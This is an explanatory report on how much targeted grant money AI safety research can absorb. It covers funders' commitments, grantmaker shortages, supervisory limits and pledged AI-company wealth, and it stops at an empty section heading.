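# How much targeted funding can AI safety research absorb?

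## What does it mean for a research field to absorb money?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because they behave in ways their makers did not intend. Much of it concerns alignment. According to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), alignment researchers look for ways to build AI that does what people intend, without harmful side effects, and that people can still oversee and control. Some look for inputs that make a language model behave in ways its developers tried to prevent. Others examine the activity inside a network for signs of a harmful action, or work on theory that might predict how a model will act in untested situations.

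The companies that build the leading models fund some AI safety research in-house. Researchers in universities, non-profit institutes and small start-ups depend largely on grants. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy formerly called Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest source of these grants, according to *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026). Hazell, who worked there for two and a half years, also names several smaller funders, including Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropy, funds research at universities and institutes around the world. Governments also contribute, for example through *The Alignment Project*, a fund led by UK AISI. Its partners include Canadian and Australian government institutes, several philanthropies, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so some of the funding for research outside the AI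 companies still comes from those companies. Employees of AI companies are a newer group of donors. Transformer reported in *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their fortunes.

A pledge is only a donor's promise. Money becomes committed when a funder awards it to a grantee, and spent when the grantee uses it for salaries, computing and other costs. Financial accounts cannot show whether the spending bought good research.

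Grantmakers move money from the first state to the second by finding, investigating and recommending grants. Many do this part-time, so the field counts them in full-time equivalents, where one unit is one person's full working time. Hazell divides their work into passive grantmaking (judging the proposals that arrive) and active grantmaking (designing projects and recruiting people to carry them out).

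### From topic to result

A targeted call, or request for proposals, invites applications for research funding on topics the funder has named. It combines active and passive grantmaking, because a grantmaker has to design the call before anyone can judge the applications.

Choosing topics for a call for proposals is slow. MATS runs paid fellowships, usually lasting some months, in which newcomers do research under a mentor. In *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, it advertises places for junior grantmakers and warns that drafting one section of a call usually takes long literature reviews and conversations with many outside experts. The funder's own knowledge also shapes the list of topics. Open Philanthropy, in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), named 21 research areas and acknowledged that they leaned towards subjects its evaluators already knew. It starred its favourites and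 marked a few others as areas where it would be hard to persuade. If no grantmaker understands a promising topic, funding for it can be delayed before a call is even written.

Applications come next, and funders try to make the first one easy. Open Philanthropy asked for 300 words and aimed to reply within two weeks. It expected to spend about $40 million, or substantially more if the applications were good enough, and described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding. Schmidt Sciences (2026) ties its call to a published research agenda and judges, among other things, whether a team has the capacity and working hours to do what it proposes. The problem at this stage may be that too few suitable people apply, or that many apply but few are suitable. UK AISI received more than 800 applications in the first round of the Alignment Project, invited 101 full proposals and funded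 60.

Someone then has to investigate the proposal, which takes up expert attention. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a typical investigation takes one to three months and around 20 hours of the applicant's time, while a complex or multi-year grant takes four to six months. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, a "research sponsor" spends four weeks helping each shortlisted team improve its proposal before a separate panel assesses it. While at Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw the organisation reject plausibly good proposals, or leave them waiting, mostly because it had too few grantmakers to evaluate them properly.

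Over 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient Giving conditionally approves eventually receive funding, but delays are common and depend on the recipient. In 2024 the median wait between approval and payment was 22 days for an American non-profit, 50 for an American university and 76 for a university abroad. For collaborations, Schmidt Sciences asks in *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) to pay one host institution, which then passes shares to the others, because researchers tend to get their money faster that way. Payment terms can also delay the money. UK AISI moved one grant scheme from payment on completion to monthly payment in arrears after applicants reported cash-flow problems, but a small organisation must still find the first month's salaries itself.

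A funder can also change its plans before it awards anything, so announced sums are a poor guide to committed ones. Coefficient Giving closed a request for proposals on AI for forecasting in February 2026 and said within three weeks that it was winding down the fund that would have paid for the grants. It kept reviewing the applications but expected to support fewer projects than it had announced. UK AISI promised a second Alignment Project round for the summer of 2026, but later wrote that a similar programme that year was unlikely.

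After receiving an award, a grantee has to hire, and the committed money can sit in its account for months without anyone doing research. If a project with a two-year grant takes nine months to find its second researcher, it either loses nine months of that person's work or needs a no-cost extension, which gives it more time but no more money. Schmidt Sciences considers such extensions case by case and does not guarantee them. The research can then stall if the team lacks compute, the processing power used to train, run and study AI models. A team may buy compute as hardware, as cloud time or as access to somebody else's model.

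In the last stage, the funder learns what the grant produced. The Alignment Project requires a final report. Coefficient Giving requires no formal reports by default but checks in with most grantees, commonly every six months. Renewing a grant requires a new investigation, which takes up the time of the same grantmakers who handle the next call for proposals.

### Capacity depends on the bar

A research field's absorptive capacity is the amount of money it can turn, in a given period, into work that its funders would judge worth paying for. This capacity falls when funders raise their funding bar, the expected value per dollar below which they reject even useful proposals.

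In an example from the charity evaluator GiveWell (2021), a year's search finds two malaria programmes, each needing $5 million and each eight times as cost-effective as giving poor people cash, plus a $20 million cash programme. The room for more funding is $10 million if the funder's bar is eight times cash and $30 million if the bar is cash itself, even though the programmes are the same. ("Room for more funding" usually means how much more money a single organisation could use well at its present stage.) A funder with $30 million and the higher bar can lower the bar, keep $20 million for the next year, or do some of each.

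In this example returns fall, meaning the extra $20 million would do some good, but less per dollar. At a hard limit, an additional dollar buys no additional work because no suitable person is available at any price within the period. GiveWell argued that Smile Train, a charity that pays for surgery, was short of skilled surgeons for its core programme, not funds. That limit is temporary, since surgeons can train other surgeons. Lowering the funding bar allows more money to be spent when returns are falling, but it doesn't help at a hard limit because it doesn't increase the number of suitable people.

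How suddenly returns fall is debatable. In the discussion of *Returns functions and funding gaps*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, one of the essay's authors doubts that the value of giving to an organisation drops steeply at any point. A commenter adds that timing matters, because a small organisation can plan riskier growth if it is promised a large sum in advance, but tends to spend the same total on its least valuable activities if the money arrives unexpectedly in small amounts.

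The vocabulary comes from economics, particularly the study of foreign aid. *Big Push versus Absorptive Capacity* (Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney, 2007) traces the idea that poor countries can use only so much aid to a 1949 World Bank report. It finds four meanings in use: slow disbursement of money already committed, macroeconomic trouble such as a rising currency that hurts exporters, a falling return on each further unit of aid, and damage to the recipient's institutions. Slow disbursement and falling returns apply to research grants almost unchanged. *Absorptive Capacity* (Eckaus, 2018) gives the economists' version, that new investment becomes less productive as the rate of investment rises. The UIA's *Limited country capacity to absorb foreign aid* defines capacity as the resources a country can invest at better than a socially acceptable rate of return, which is equivalent to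 setting a funding bar.

In management research, "absorptive capacity" refers to knowledge rather than money. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use.

Aid economists have tried to measure absorptive capacity, without much success. The crudest method, which Haider (2018) describes in *Aid absorption*, divides the money a recipient has spent by the money donors have offered. This ratio is easy to calculate but can mislead. A donor under pressure to spend its budget can raise the ratio by paying for poor projects, and Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney cite evidence that donors tend to disburse committed funds regardless of how the recipient performs. A low ratio may also reflect the donors' own failings. Haider lists clumsy procedures and a weak grasp of local conditions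 among the causes of low absorption.

### The scarcest input

Research needs several things at once, and a simple model treats them as ingredients in fixed proportions. Let *B* be the budget, *c* the cost of one researcher for one year, *s* the number of supervisors, *k* the number of junior researchers each can guide, and *q* the number of qualified candidates. Then

spending = *c* × the smallest of (*B* ÷ *c*), (*s* × *k*) and *q*.

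The product *s* × *k* is the field's supervisory capacity, the number of junior researchers that the available senior researchers can guide without a loss of quality. One could add similar limits for compute or grantmakers' time, and the smallest limit would set the total.

Suppose a funding call has $12 million to spend in one year. Employing a researcher for a year costs $300,000, so the money would pay for 40 people, and plenty of qualified candidates apply. But there are only six supervisors, whose own salaries come from elsewhere, and each can guide four researchers. The call can therefore absorb only $7.2 million, enough for 24 people.

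| Budget | Supervisors | Researchers who start | Spent | Unspent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 million | 6 | 24 | $7.2 million | $4.8 million |
| $24 million | 6 | 24 | $7.2 million | $16.8 million |
| $12 million | 7 | 28 | $8.4 million | $3.6 million |
| $12 million | 10 | 40 | $12 million | $0 |
| $12 million | 12 | 40 | $12 million | $0 |

Doubling the budget would only increase the unspent balance, while adding a seventh supervisor would allow $1.2 million more in spending. Beyond ten supervisors, money is the limit again, so an eleventh would not increase spending.

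Real inputs are more flexible. A research manager, who supports and organises other people's research without necessarily leading it scientifically, might take over enough planning and feedback for each supervisor to guide five people. Thirty people could then start, and spending would reach $9 million, excluding the managers' pay. Funders can try something similar with bundled support, a grant that comes with other inputs such as compute, expert advice, mentoring or administration. The Alignment Project offers cloud credits and access to alignment experts along with cash, and Schmidt Sciences offers help from software engineers.

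The supervisors could also take six people each. That would put 36 researchers to work and spend $10.8 million, but each researcher would get less guidance. If the work of the last twelve fell below the funding bar, the field's absorptive capacity would still be $7.2 million.

Capacity also changes over time, and funding can bring about some of the change. Suppose six of the 24 researchers are ready to supervise after three years and the original six supervisors stay. There would then be places for 48 researchers, more than the $12 million could fund. GiveWell's capacity grew in a similar way. It expected to find about $450 million of opportunities above its bar in 2021, compared with roughly $200 million the year before. It said the biggest reason was the growth of its research staff, from 17 people in 2019 to 22 in 2021. But it had also begun to accept opportunities that were only as good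 as its existing ones, or slightly worse, so staff growth explains only part of the increase. The economist Jeffrey Sachs argued that limited absorptive capacity is why a country needs aid, not a reason to withhold it. This applies to a research funder only if it spends some of the money on building capacity and can wait for that capacity to develop.

A targeted call reaches these limits sooner than an open one, because every term in the model except the budget shrinks when the funder names a topic. If only two of the six supervisors work in the named area, the call can start eight researchers and spend $2.4 million. The other four supervisors can contribute little unless they change subject. Cohen and Levinthal, though writing about firms, give a reason to expect that change to be slow. They argue that people learn most easily what is close to what they already know, so expertise shifts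 in small steps.

Funders can reduce the effect by supporting people from outside the field. Open Philanthropy encouraged people who had barely thought about its topics to apply, saying that many researchers had switched into safety in recent years and done valuable work. The Alignment Project's first awards went to economists and mathematicians as well as computer scientists. But newcomers need to talk to someone who knows the field. UK AISI offers its grantees an experienced alignment researcher to discuss ideas with, but these researchers, like any supervisors, have limited time.

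## How much money is there, and have funders had trouble spending it?

Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety doubled in 2025 and are on course to nearly triple in 2026. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field, for example through courses, fellowships and university groups). In September 2026 it expected its total for the year to exceed $1 billion. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

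These are commitments, and grantees may take two or three years to spend them.

### Why the published totals differ

Coefficient Giving has also published much smaller totals, because its teams count different things. Its technical AI safety team funds research projects and research organisations, and leaves most fieldbuilding to colleagues. Mendel (2025), in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, put that team's grants at $40 million in 2024 and expected over $140 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives $46 million and $157 million for the same years. The chief executive's previous annual review, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025), gives roughly $50 million for 2024. The small differences may come from cut-off dates or from grants that two teams shared.

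A separate team that funds AI governance and policy moved over $140 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (2026) (GCR stands for global catastrophic risks). The division that includes all these teams, and also funds biosecurity, expected to move over $500 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team* (2025).

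| Coefficient Giving's grants | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety team | $40–50 million | $157 million | – |
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion (forecast) |
| AI governance and policy team | – | over $140 million | – |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |
| Whole catastrophic-risk division | – | over $500 million (forecast) | around $1 billion (spring forecast) |

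The rows overlap, so adding up a column would count some money twice. But $351 million, $140 million and $65 million add up to $556 million, which fits the division's forecast for 2025. This suggests that the policy grants are not included in the $351 million.

In March 2026, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because some teams would put their time into starting new organisations that could absorb more money later. By spring the division expected to commit around $1 billion across AI and biosecurity, and by September it expected to pass $1 billion excluding biosecurity.

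### Other funders

The other philanthropic funders are much smaller, and some publish only a total for all their causes. For example, Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* (2025) reports that Longview directed more than $50 million in 2025, but that total includes work on nuclear weapons. An asterisk in the table marks an estimate.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
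| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion (forecast) | Technical safety, security, fieldbuilding |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $50 million | $350 million* | 2025 figure includes nuclear and other causes |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million* | AI resilience, including biosecurity and cybersecurity |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million* | $100 million (planned) | Includes AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems |
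| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million (planned) | Mostly AI risk |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million* | Academic safety research |

The estimates are rough. The Longview estimate is twice the amount by which the running total on its website grew in the first half of 2026. The estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, would be a quarter of the $1 billion it plans to give to all its causes this year. The 2026 column adds up to about $1.75 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. That sum includes some work outside AI safety and leaves out governments, individual donors and what AI companies spend on their own research.

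Adding grantees' announcements to funders' totals would count some dollars twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports that the research organisation obtained over $30 million in commitments during 2025. Its backers include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. FAR.AI also makes its own grants through a programme funded with $12 million from Open Philanthropy, as its *Grantmaking* describes. The programme considers only researchers nominated by established experts, because FAR.AI lacks the capacity to evaluate open applications. Open Philanthropy could record the $12 million as committed long before FAR.AI had chosen anyone to receive it.

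Few funders separate the stages in their accounts, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund does in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Of the money its advisers recommended, the fund had already paid out $6.15 million through "speculation grants", which it makes before the main round finishes. Another $50,000 of these grants was awaiting payment, and $880,000 depended on recipients raising matching donations.

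### Promised money

Donors have pledged the largest sums but not yet given them. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and that 80% was worth about $112 billion at the IPO price.

The value of the pledge moves with the share price. By 4 December the shares stood about 45% above the offer price, as Fortune (December 2026) noted in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, which would make the pledge worth roughly $162 billion. An 80% fall from the offer price would leave it worth about $22 billion. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around that share of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent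 got an answer of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen also suspects that established donors, such as Dustin Moskovitz of Good Ventures (Coefficient Giving's main funding partner) and Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, hold much of their wealth in AI. If so, a crash would reduce their wealth as well as the value of the pledge.

The pledged gift becomes irrevocable only when the donor transfers shares to a charity or to a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants). Even then, the money may not reach a research organisation soon, because American law sets no deadline for donor-advised funds to pass it on.

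Founders and staff also can't usually sell their shares straight after a listing, because the banks running it normally ask them to sign a lock-up agreement, commonly for about 180 days. A lock-up of that length would end on 18 May 2027. These agreements often allow gifts during the lock-up if the recipient accepts the same restriction, so a charity might own valuable shares but be unable to sell them to pay salaries. After the lock-up ends, large holders tend to sell in stages to avoid pushing down the price. A safety organisation planning its 2027 budget therefore can't treat the pledges as income for that year.

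Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, values this at $100 billion if the company is worth $2 trillion; at the offer price it would be about $75 billion. The fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it can make large donations to non-profits or pay groups of people directly. It also won't be subject to the rule that American private foundations must distribute about 5% of their assets each year.

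Safety researchers outside Anthropic may get little of that money. Anthropic says that much of its public-benefit work, including research on AI safety and on the inner workings of models, will continue inside the company, and that the fund is for other kinds of giving. It has suggested using the fund to respond to AI's effects on jobs, an area to which it has already committed $200 million.

Staff giving may matter more for AI safety than the fund does. Anthropic matched the donations of early employees at three to one, so an employee who gave shares worth $1 million could direct $4 million to charity. According to Olson, about half of all employees now take part in donation matching. Several founders and some staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good and has long treated AI risk as a priority. But effective altruists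 also give heavily to global health and animal welfare.

The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI, a stake Olson values at about $130 billion. Unlike the Anthropic pledges, this wealth already belongs to a charitable body. The foundation can't easily spend it all, though, because most of it is shares in a company the foundation controls. The $1 billion it plans to give in 2026 is less than 1% of the stake, and that money also has to cover health research and community support.

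None of these promises comes with a published share for AI safety, so the possible range is very wide. If a tenth of the co-founders' $112 billion went to AI safety over ten years, it would supply about $1.1 billion a year, roughly doubling what Coefficient Giving now commits. If half went over five years, it would supply more than $11 billion a year. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) estimates total new charitable giving at $40 billion a year, a figure that depends on two share listings.

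Good Ventures, an established donor, is speeding up its spending in several fields at once, which is a reason for caution about AI safety's share. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have raised their commitments to global health programmes that GiveWell recommends to $4.5 billion over three years. They allotted $1 billion of this to 2026, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year.

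### How large is the field?

In September 2025, Stephen McAleese counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents in AI safety, including people who work on policy. If the field kept growing at the rate it had since McAleese's 2022 count, it would have reached around 1,400 by the spring of 2026. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving thinks even 1,400 is too low, because McAleese undercounted safety staff at AI companies and missed academics who do relevant work outside safety organisations.

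Coefficient Giving's $351 million in 2025 works out to about $320,000 for each of the 1,100 people, and a billion dollars in 2026 to about $710,000 for each of the 1,400. The comparison is crude, but the money nearly tripled while the head count rose by about a quarter.

Neither ratio is an average grant, because many of the people counted work for AI companies or governments and need no grant. Counting only grant-funded researchers would raise the money per person. Spreading multi-year awards over their terms would lower it, since a three-year grant is counted in full in its first year. If McAleese missed half the field, the 2026 ratio would fall to about $360,000, but money would still have grown faster than staff plausibly could, because a field like this rarely triples its experienced workforce in a year.

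At $300,000 per researcher-year, as in the first section's example, $1 billion would pay for about 3,300 researcher-years. That is enough to employ 1,100 people for three years, as many as McAleese counted in the entire field in 2025. Some of the money will go on compute, events and buildings, so spending it all would take fewer new people than that, but it would still require hiring on a scale that the field has not managed before.

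### When Open Philanthropy spent too slowly

In the clearest admission of underspending, Berger judged in a review of 2024 that Open Philanthropy had spent too slowly on technical AI safety, should have expanded its support earlier, and was now "playing catchup".

Berger's two main reasons are that Open Philanthropy struggled to hire qualified senior people and that it had been disappointed by the results of its earlier technical grants. Its search for an experienced outsider to lead the technical programme failed, and Peter Favaloro, already on the staff, took over in late 2024. Meanwhile, AI systems had become capable enough for researchers to test predictions about dangerous behaviour directly, and Berger thinks the organisation was slow to see how much this raised the value of technical work.

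The second reason makes it less clear that good opportunities were scarce, because funders judge absorptive capacity by their own standards. A funder that underrates a type of research will believe that the field can absorb little money. According to Berger, Open Philanthropy may have failed to recognise some good opportunities that existed in 2024. Coefficient Giving says that by early 2025 the organisation had concluded that technical progress was limited by funding and talent, and no longer by a lack of useful lines of research.

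Open Philanthropy staff already thought technical giving was too low before 2024. *New roles on my team*, an earlier recruitment post from the organisation, describes that giving as far below the level it should eventually reach. Open Philanthropy knew of the gap for years before closing it.

Underspending remained a worry in 2026, even as commitments rose. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026), who leads Coefficient Giving's governance team, warned that for each grantmaker the organization fails to hire, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. Muehlhauser estimated that each new recruit to its AI teams would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and said that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions into AI safety and governance over several years, through grants and investments.

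A commenter on that post found this hard to reconcile with the state of the organisations, and named five, including the evaluation groups METR and Apollo, that they thought could put an extra $10 million to good use. Muehlhauser declined to discuss individual cases but offered several general explanations. An organisation may want money from other funders to avoid depending on one. It may have room for more funding that Coefficient Giving hasn't had time to investigate, or it may already be waiting for a renewal. It may also have uses for the money that would do some good but fall below the funding bar.

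Only the last explanation concerns the field's capacity to do good work. The others concern how funders divide the work and how long investigations take. Unspent money in a donor's account is therefore weak evidence that the field has run out of useful projects.

### What the calls awarded

The 2025 technical call is the best recent test of whether a large targeted budget attracts applicants. Coefficient Giving opened it in February 2025 and planned to award about $40 million over five months, mostly in grants of between $50,000 and $5 million. It closed the call to new applicants on 15 April. The form stayed open until 15 July, mainly for applicants it had asked to revise their first submission, but late applications faced a high bar and slower replies because most of the staff had moved on to other stages of the work.

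Coefficient Giving says the call helped to more than triple its technical team's total giving, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million across more than 200 grants in 2025, but gives no separate total for the call. The team also increased its support for established organisations, so the call's share of the $111 million rise is unclear. If other giving had stayed level, the call would account for the whole rise, nearly three times its planned budget of $40 million. If the call awarded exactly $40 million, other technical grants must have risen to $117 million. The true figure could lie between $40 million and $111 million, or somewhat below $40 million if renewals grew even faster.

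Demand appears to have been strong. In *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025), Coefficient Giving's team reported substantial interest from researchers throughout the year. It hoped to reopen the call, perhaps permanently, if it could hire enough people to run it.

In one of the few statements about grant quality, Mendel wrote that the technical team had tripled both its staff and its grants that year, with about the same distribution of impact per dollar as before. If so, returns hardly fell as grants grew from $40 million to $140 million. But this is the team's own judgement, in a post written to recruit grantmakers, and most of the projects it covers had had less than a year to produce results.

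Smaller calls have had little trouble committing their budgets. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by the leading AI developers, runs the AI Safety Fund, which has had over $10 million since late 2023. In one round, the fund awarded more than $5 million to 11 grantees chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Schmidt Sciences announced a $10 million programme for foundational safety research and supported 27 projects. UK AISI had increased funding for its Alignment Project from £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, by the time it announced the first awards.

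These results show that a call for $5 million or $10 million can attract several times as many applicants as it can support, but not how the field would respond to a call for $500 million. Coefficient Giving's commitments in 2026 average about $2.7 million a day, so it now commits as much as the AI Safety Fund's whole budget about every four days. The funder of a small call can also pick the best applicants from a pool that bigger funders draw on too, and some researchers apply to all of them.

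### What the 2026 surge shows

The jump to $1 billion seems at first to refute the claim that the field can't absorb much more. Coefficient Giving found opportunities it considered worth three times as much as those of 2025, and it still expects to turn down many good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. If the field had been at a hard limit in 2025, Coefficient Giving should have found nothing more to fund above its bar.

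But much of the increase comes from awarding several years' money at once. Coefficient Giving approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Kairos, which supports university groups and other routes into the field, received $50 million for two years. The three awards total $188 million, or about $83 million a year if spread evenly over their terms.

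Spending across the whole portfolio could lag well behind commitments. If grantees spend half of each year's awards in the year they receive them and half in the next, their spending in 2026 would be half of the $351 million awarded in 2025 plus half of the $1 billion awarded in 2026, or about $680 million. If they instead take a year to hire and then spend the money evenly over the next two years, their spending in 2026 would come from the 2024 and 2025 awards and total only $260 million. The August awards are more likely to follow the slower pattern, since they came late in the year and some went to organisations that barely existed.

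The largest award, for example, is the $160 million that Coefficient Giving approved for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. It exceeds the technical team's total giving in 2025, and it required far fewer investigations than the 200 or more grants made that year. Even a well-run new organisation needs time to recruit researchers and find them somewhere to work.

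Rising costs can also make spending grow faster than research. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to budget for more compute and competitive salaries. If an organisation with 50 researchers raises average pay from $200,000 to $300,000, it spends another $5 million a year without hiring anyone. The pay rise may be worthwhile if it stops people leaving for AI companies, but in a table of grants it would look the same as extra absorptive capacity.

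The speed at which the forecasts changed also suggests that the main change was in how the funder works, not in the supply of senior researchers. In March, Coefficient Giving thought its AI giving might not grow much. In August, it committed as much in one month as in the previous year. Six months is too short to train a new generation of senior researchers, but long enough to change a funder's process. Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations, required fewer people to approve a typical grant and made larger grants. It gave an initial $10 million to an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is founding to draw mathematicians into AI safety, and approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation.

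The surge therefore refutes the narrow claim that funders could find no more than a few hundred million dollars' worth of projects above their bar. It doesn't show whether grantees can hire quickly enough to use the money as planned. Kairos doubled in size in six months and aims to double again in the next six, while Epoch AI intends to roughly triple its capacity. If they and others meet those plans, spending should start to catch up with commitments in 2027. If they don't, some of the money will remain unspent in grantees' accounts, but Coefficient Giving's totals for 2026 will stay the same.

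## Is the shortage in good proposals or in people to judge them?

In September 2026, with its commitments on course to nearly triple, Coefficient Giving still described staff time as the main limit on its impact. Muehlhauser wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025) that funders get no promising applications for most of the work they would like to support. Staff time and good proposals can both be scarce, because grantmakers help create proposals as well as judge them.

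### How grantmakers spend their time

In passive grantmaking, a grantmaker can change a proposal as well as judge it and recommend it to senior colleagues. According to Hazell, the grantmaker may ask for a budget that expands one strand of work and shrinks another, or make the second half of the money conditional on milestones. Mendel, of Coefficient Giving's technical team, describes a researcher who asked for $10,000 of compute for a single experiment. After several conversations, Mendel granted the researcher and a colleague $1 million to try something much larger, and they founded Theorem, a company that develops ways to prove mathematically that software does what it should.

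Active grantmaking starts without a proposal. The grantmaker works out what project would fill a gap, looks for someone to lead it, persuades that person to take the money, and then reshapes the plan around the leader's strengths. Muehlhauser says this takes much more staff time than handling applications and renewals. An application already comes with a plan and someone to carry it out. To spot the gap, an active grantmaker also needs to know who is working on what, which takes a lot of reading and conversation. If nobody suitable will lead the project, this work produces no grant.

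To use made-up numbers, suppose a grantmaker has 1,000 hours a year, and that investigating a $1 million application takes 40 hours while creating a $1 million project takes 200. The grantmaker can award $25 million by investigating applications or $5 million by creating projects. Creating projects is the better use of the year only if each one does more than five times as much good as a typical application it would otherwise fund. But if each new project could use $5 million, both methods would award $25 million.

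Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals covered six areas, including policy development, law and international governance. Applicants first sent an expression of interest, which Coefficient Giving suggested should take no more than an hour, and those who passed spent two to six hours on a full proposal. The organisation hoped to keep the call open indefinitely, but warned that it might have to pause it if it ran short of staff. It closed the call on 25 January 2026 so that staff could spend more time finding and filling gaps themselves. It still expected to give more to AI governance in 2026 than in 2025.

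Muehlhauser later said the team would rather have had enough staff to keep the call open and look for projects at the same time. The closure is therefore evidence of a staff shortage. It also suggests that the call wasn't bringing in the projects the team wanted most, since closing it to look for projects would otherwise have made little sense.

Grantmakers also do work besides making grants. This took about a third of Hazell's time and included advising grantees on strategy, introducing people who might work together, and hiring and training other grantmakers.

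### A few dozen people

In March 2026, Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. Hazell spent 20 minutes on this estimate and described it as low-confidence. Hazell thought the total might be 70 to 90 if it included programme leaders, advisers and people in similar roles.

If 30 to 60 people direct the roughly $1.75 billion that the main philanthropic funders may give in 2026, each handles between $29 million and $58 million. Even if there are 120 of them, each handles about $15 million. The funders' own staff numbers also suggest a small workforce. Longview Philanthropy went into 2026 with six AI grantmakers. Coefficient Giving's technical team had three grant investigators in late 2025 and made more than 200 grants that year, which would be more than one a week for each investigator if those three did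 all the work.

In an advertisement for its catastrophic-risk teams, which include biosecurity, Coefficient Giving (2026) estimated that one more grantmaker adds an average of over $10 million a year. Muehlhauser estimated that a new AI grantmaker adds over $30 million in their first year, and thought over $100 million plausible. Both figures come from job advertisements, and recruiters have a reason to make the work sound important.

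Funders have a lot of money per person and have tried to hire more people, but Muehlhauser says that hiring rounds routinely end with fewer recruits than planned. When a strong candidate turns down an offer, often nobody else takes the job, so Muehlhauser expects each missed hire to leave money unspent. Coefficient Giving extended the deadline of its spring 2026 hiring round because too few people had applied. Mendel says the technical team looks for people who could succeed as researchers, and most of them would rather do research. The team expected to lower its hiring bar slightly but feared that lowering it a lot would do long-term damage.

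Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked why charities couldn't hire some of the many bright young people who want to work for them. Hazell answered that grantmakers needed to be fairly senior, with perhaps six years of work experience. Muehlhauser disagreed, pointing out that four people on the governance team, including Hazell, had joined during or soon after their studies and directed a great deal of money within 18 months. But he said the team could take only so many new graduates before it needed more experienced people to manage them. Grantmaking is therefore also limited by supervisory capacity, which money alone won't expand quickly.

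### The year the technical team tripled

The best evidence that the shortage is in grantmakers is the technical team's growth in 2025. Its staff tripled and its grants rose from $40 million to over $140 million, while impact per dollar, according to Mendel, stayed about the same.

As the team added grantmakers, grants per head rose by about a sixth and the team saw no decline in quality. If good proposals had been the scarce input, each person would have found less to fund or the grants would have got worse. A colleague of Mendel's said that without Mendel, the team would have made fewer and less valuable grants in theory and in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), because the colleague knew those subjects less well. On this account, the team found more good grants because new grantmakers could judge subjects nobody on the team could judge before.

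That is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, partly because the team was assessing its own work. The team's new head, its large call for proposals and the organisation's higher opinion of technical research could each also have raised the total. The organisation may have decided to spend more, and so both hired staff and made bigger grants, in which case the hiring may not have caused much of the growth. And a grantmaker can add $5 million to the total by enlarging one renewal, which may take little more work than renewing the grant at its old size.

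The comparison is good evidence against a hard limit on proposals at $40 million a year, since the team found another $100 million of work it considered just as valuable. It is weaker evidence about how much each additional grantmaker contributed. Outside researchers could test the claim about quality by scoring a sample of grants from both years without knowing the year of each grant.

### Could part-time evaluators do the job?

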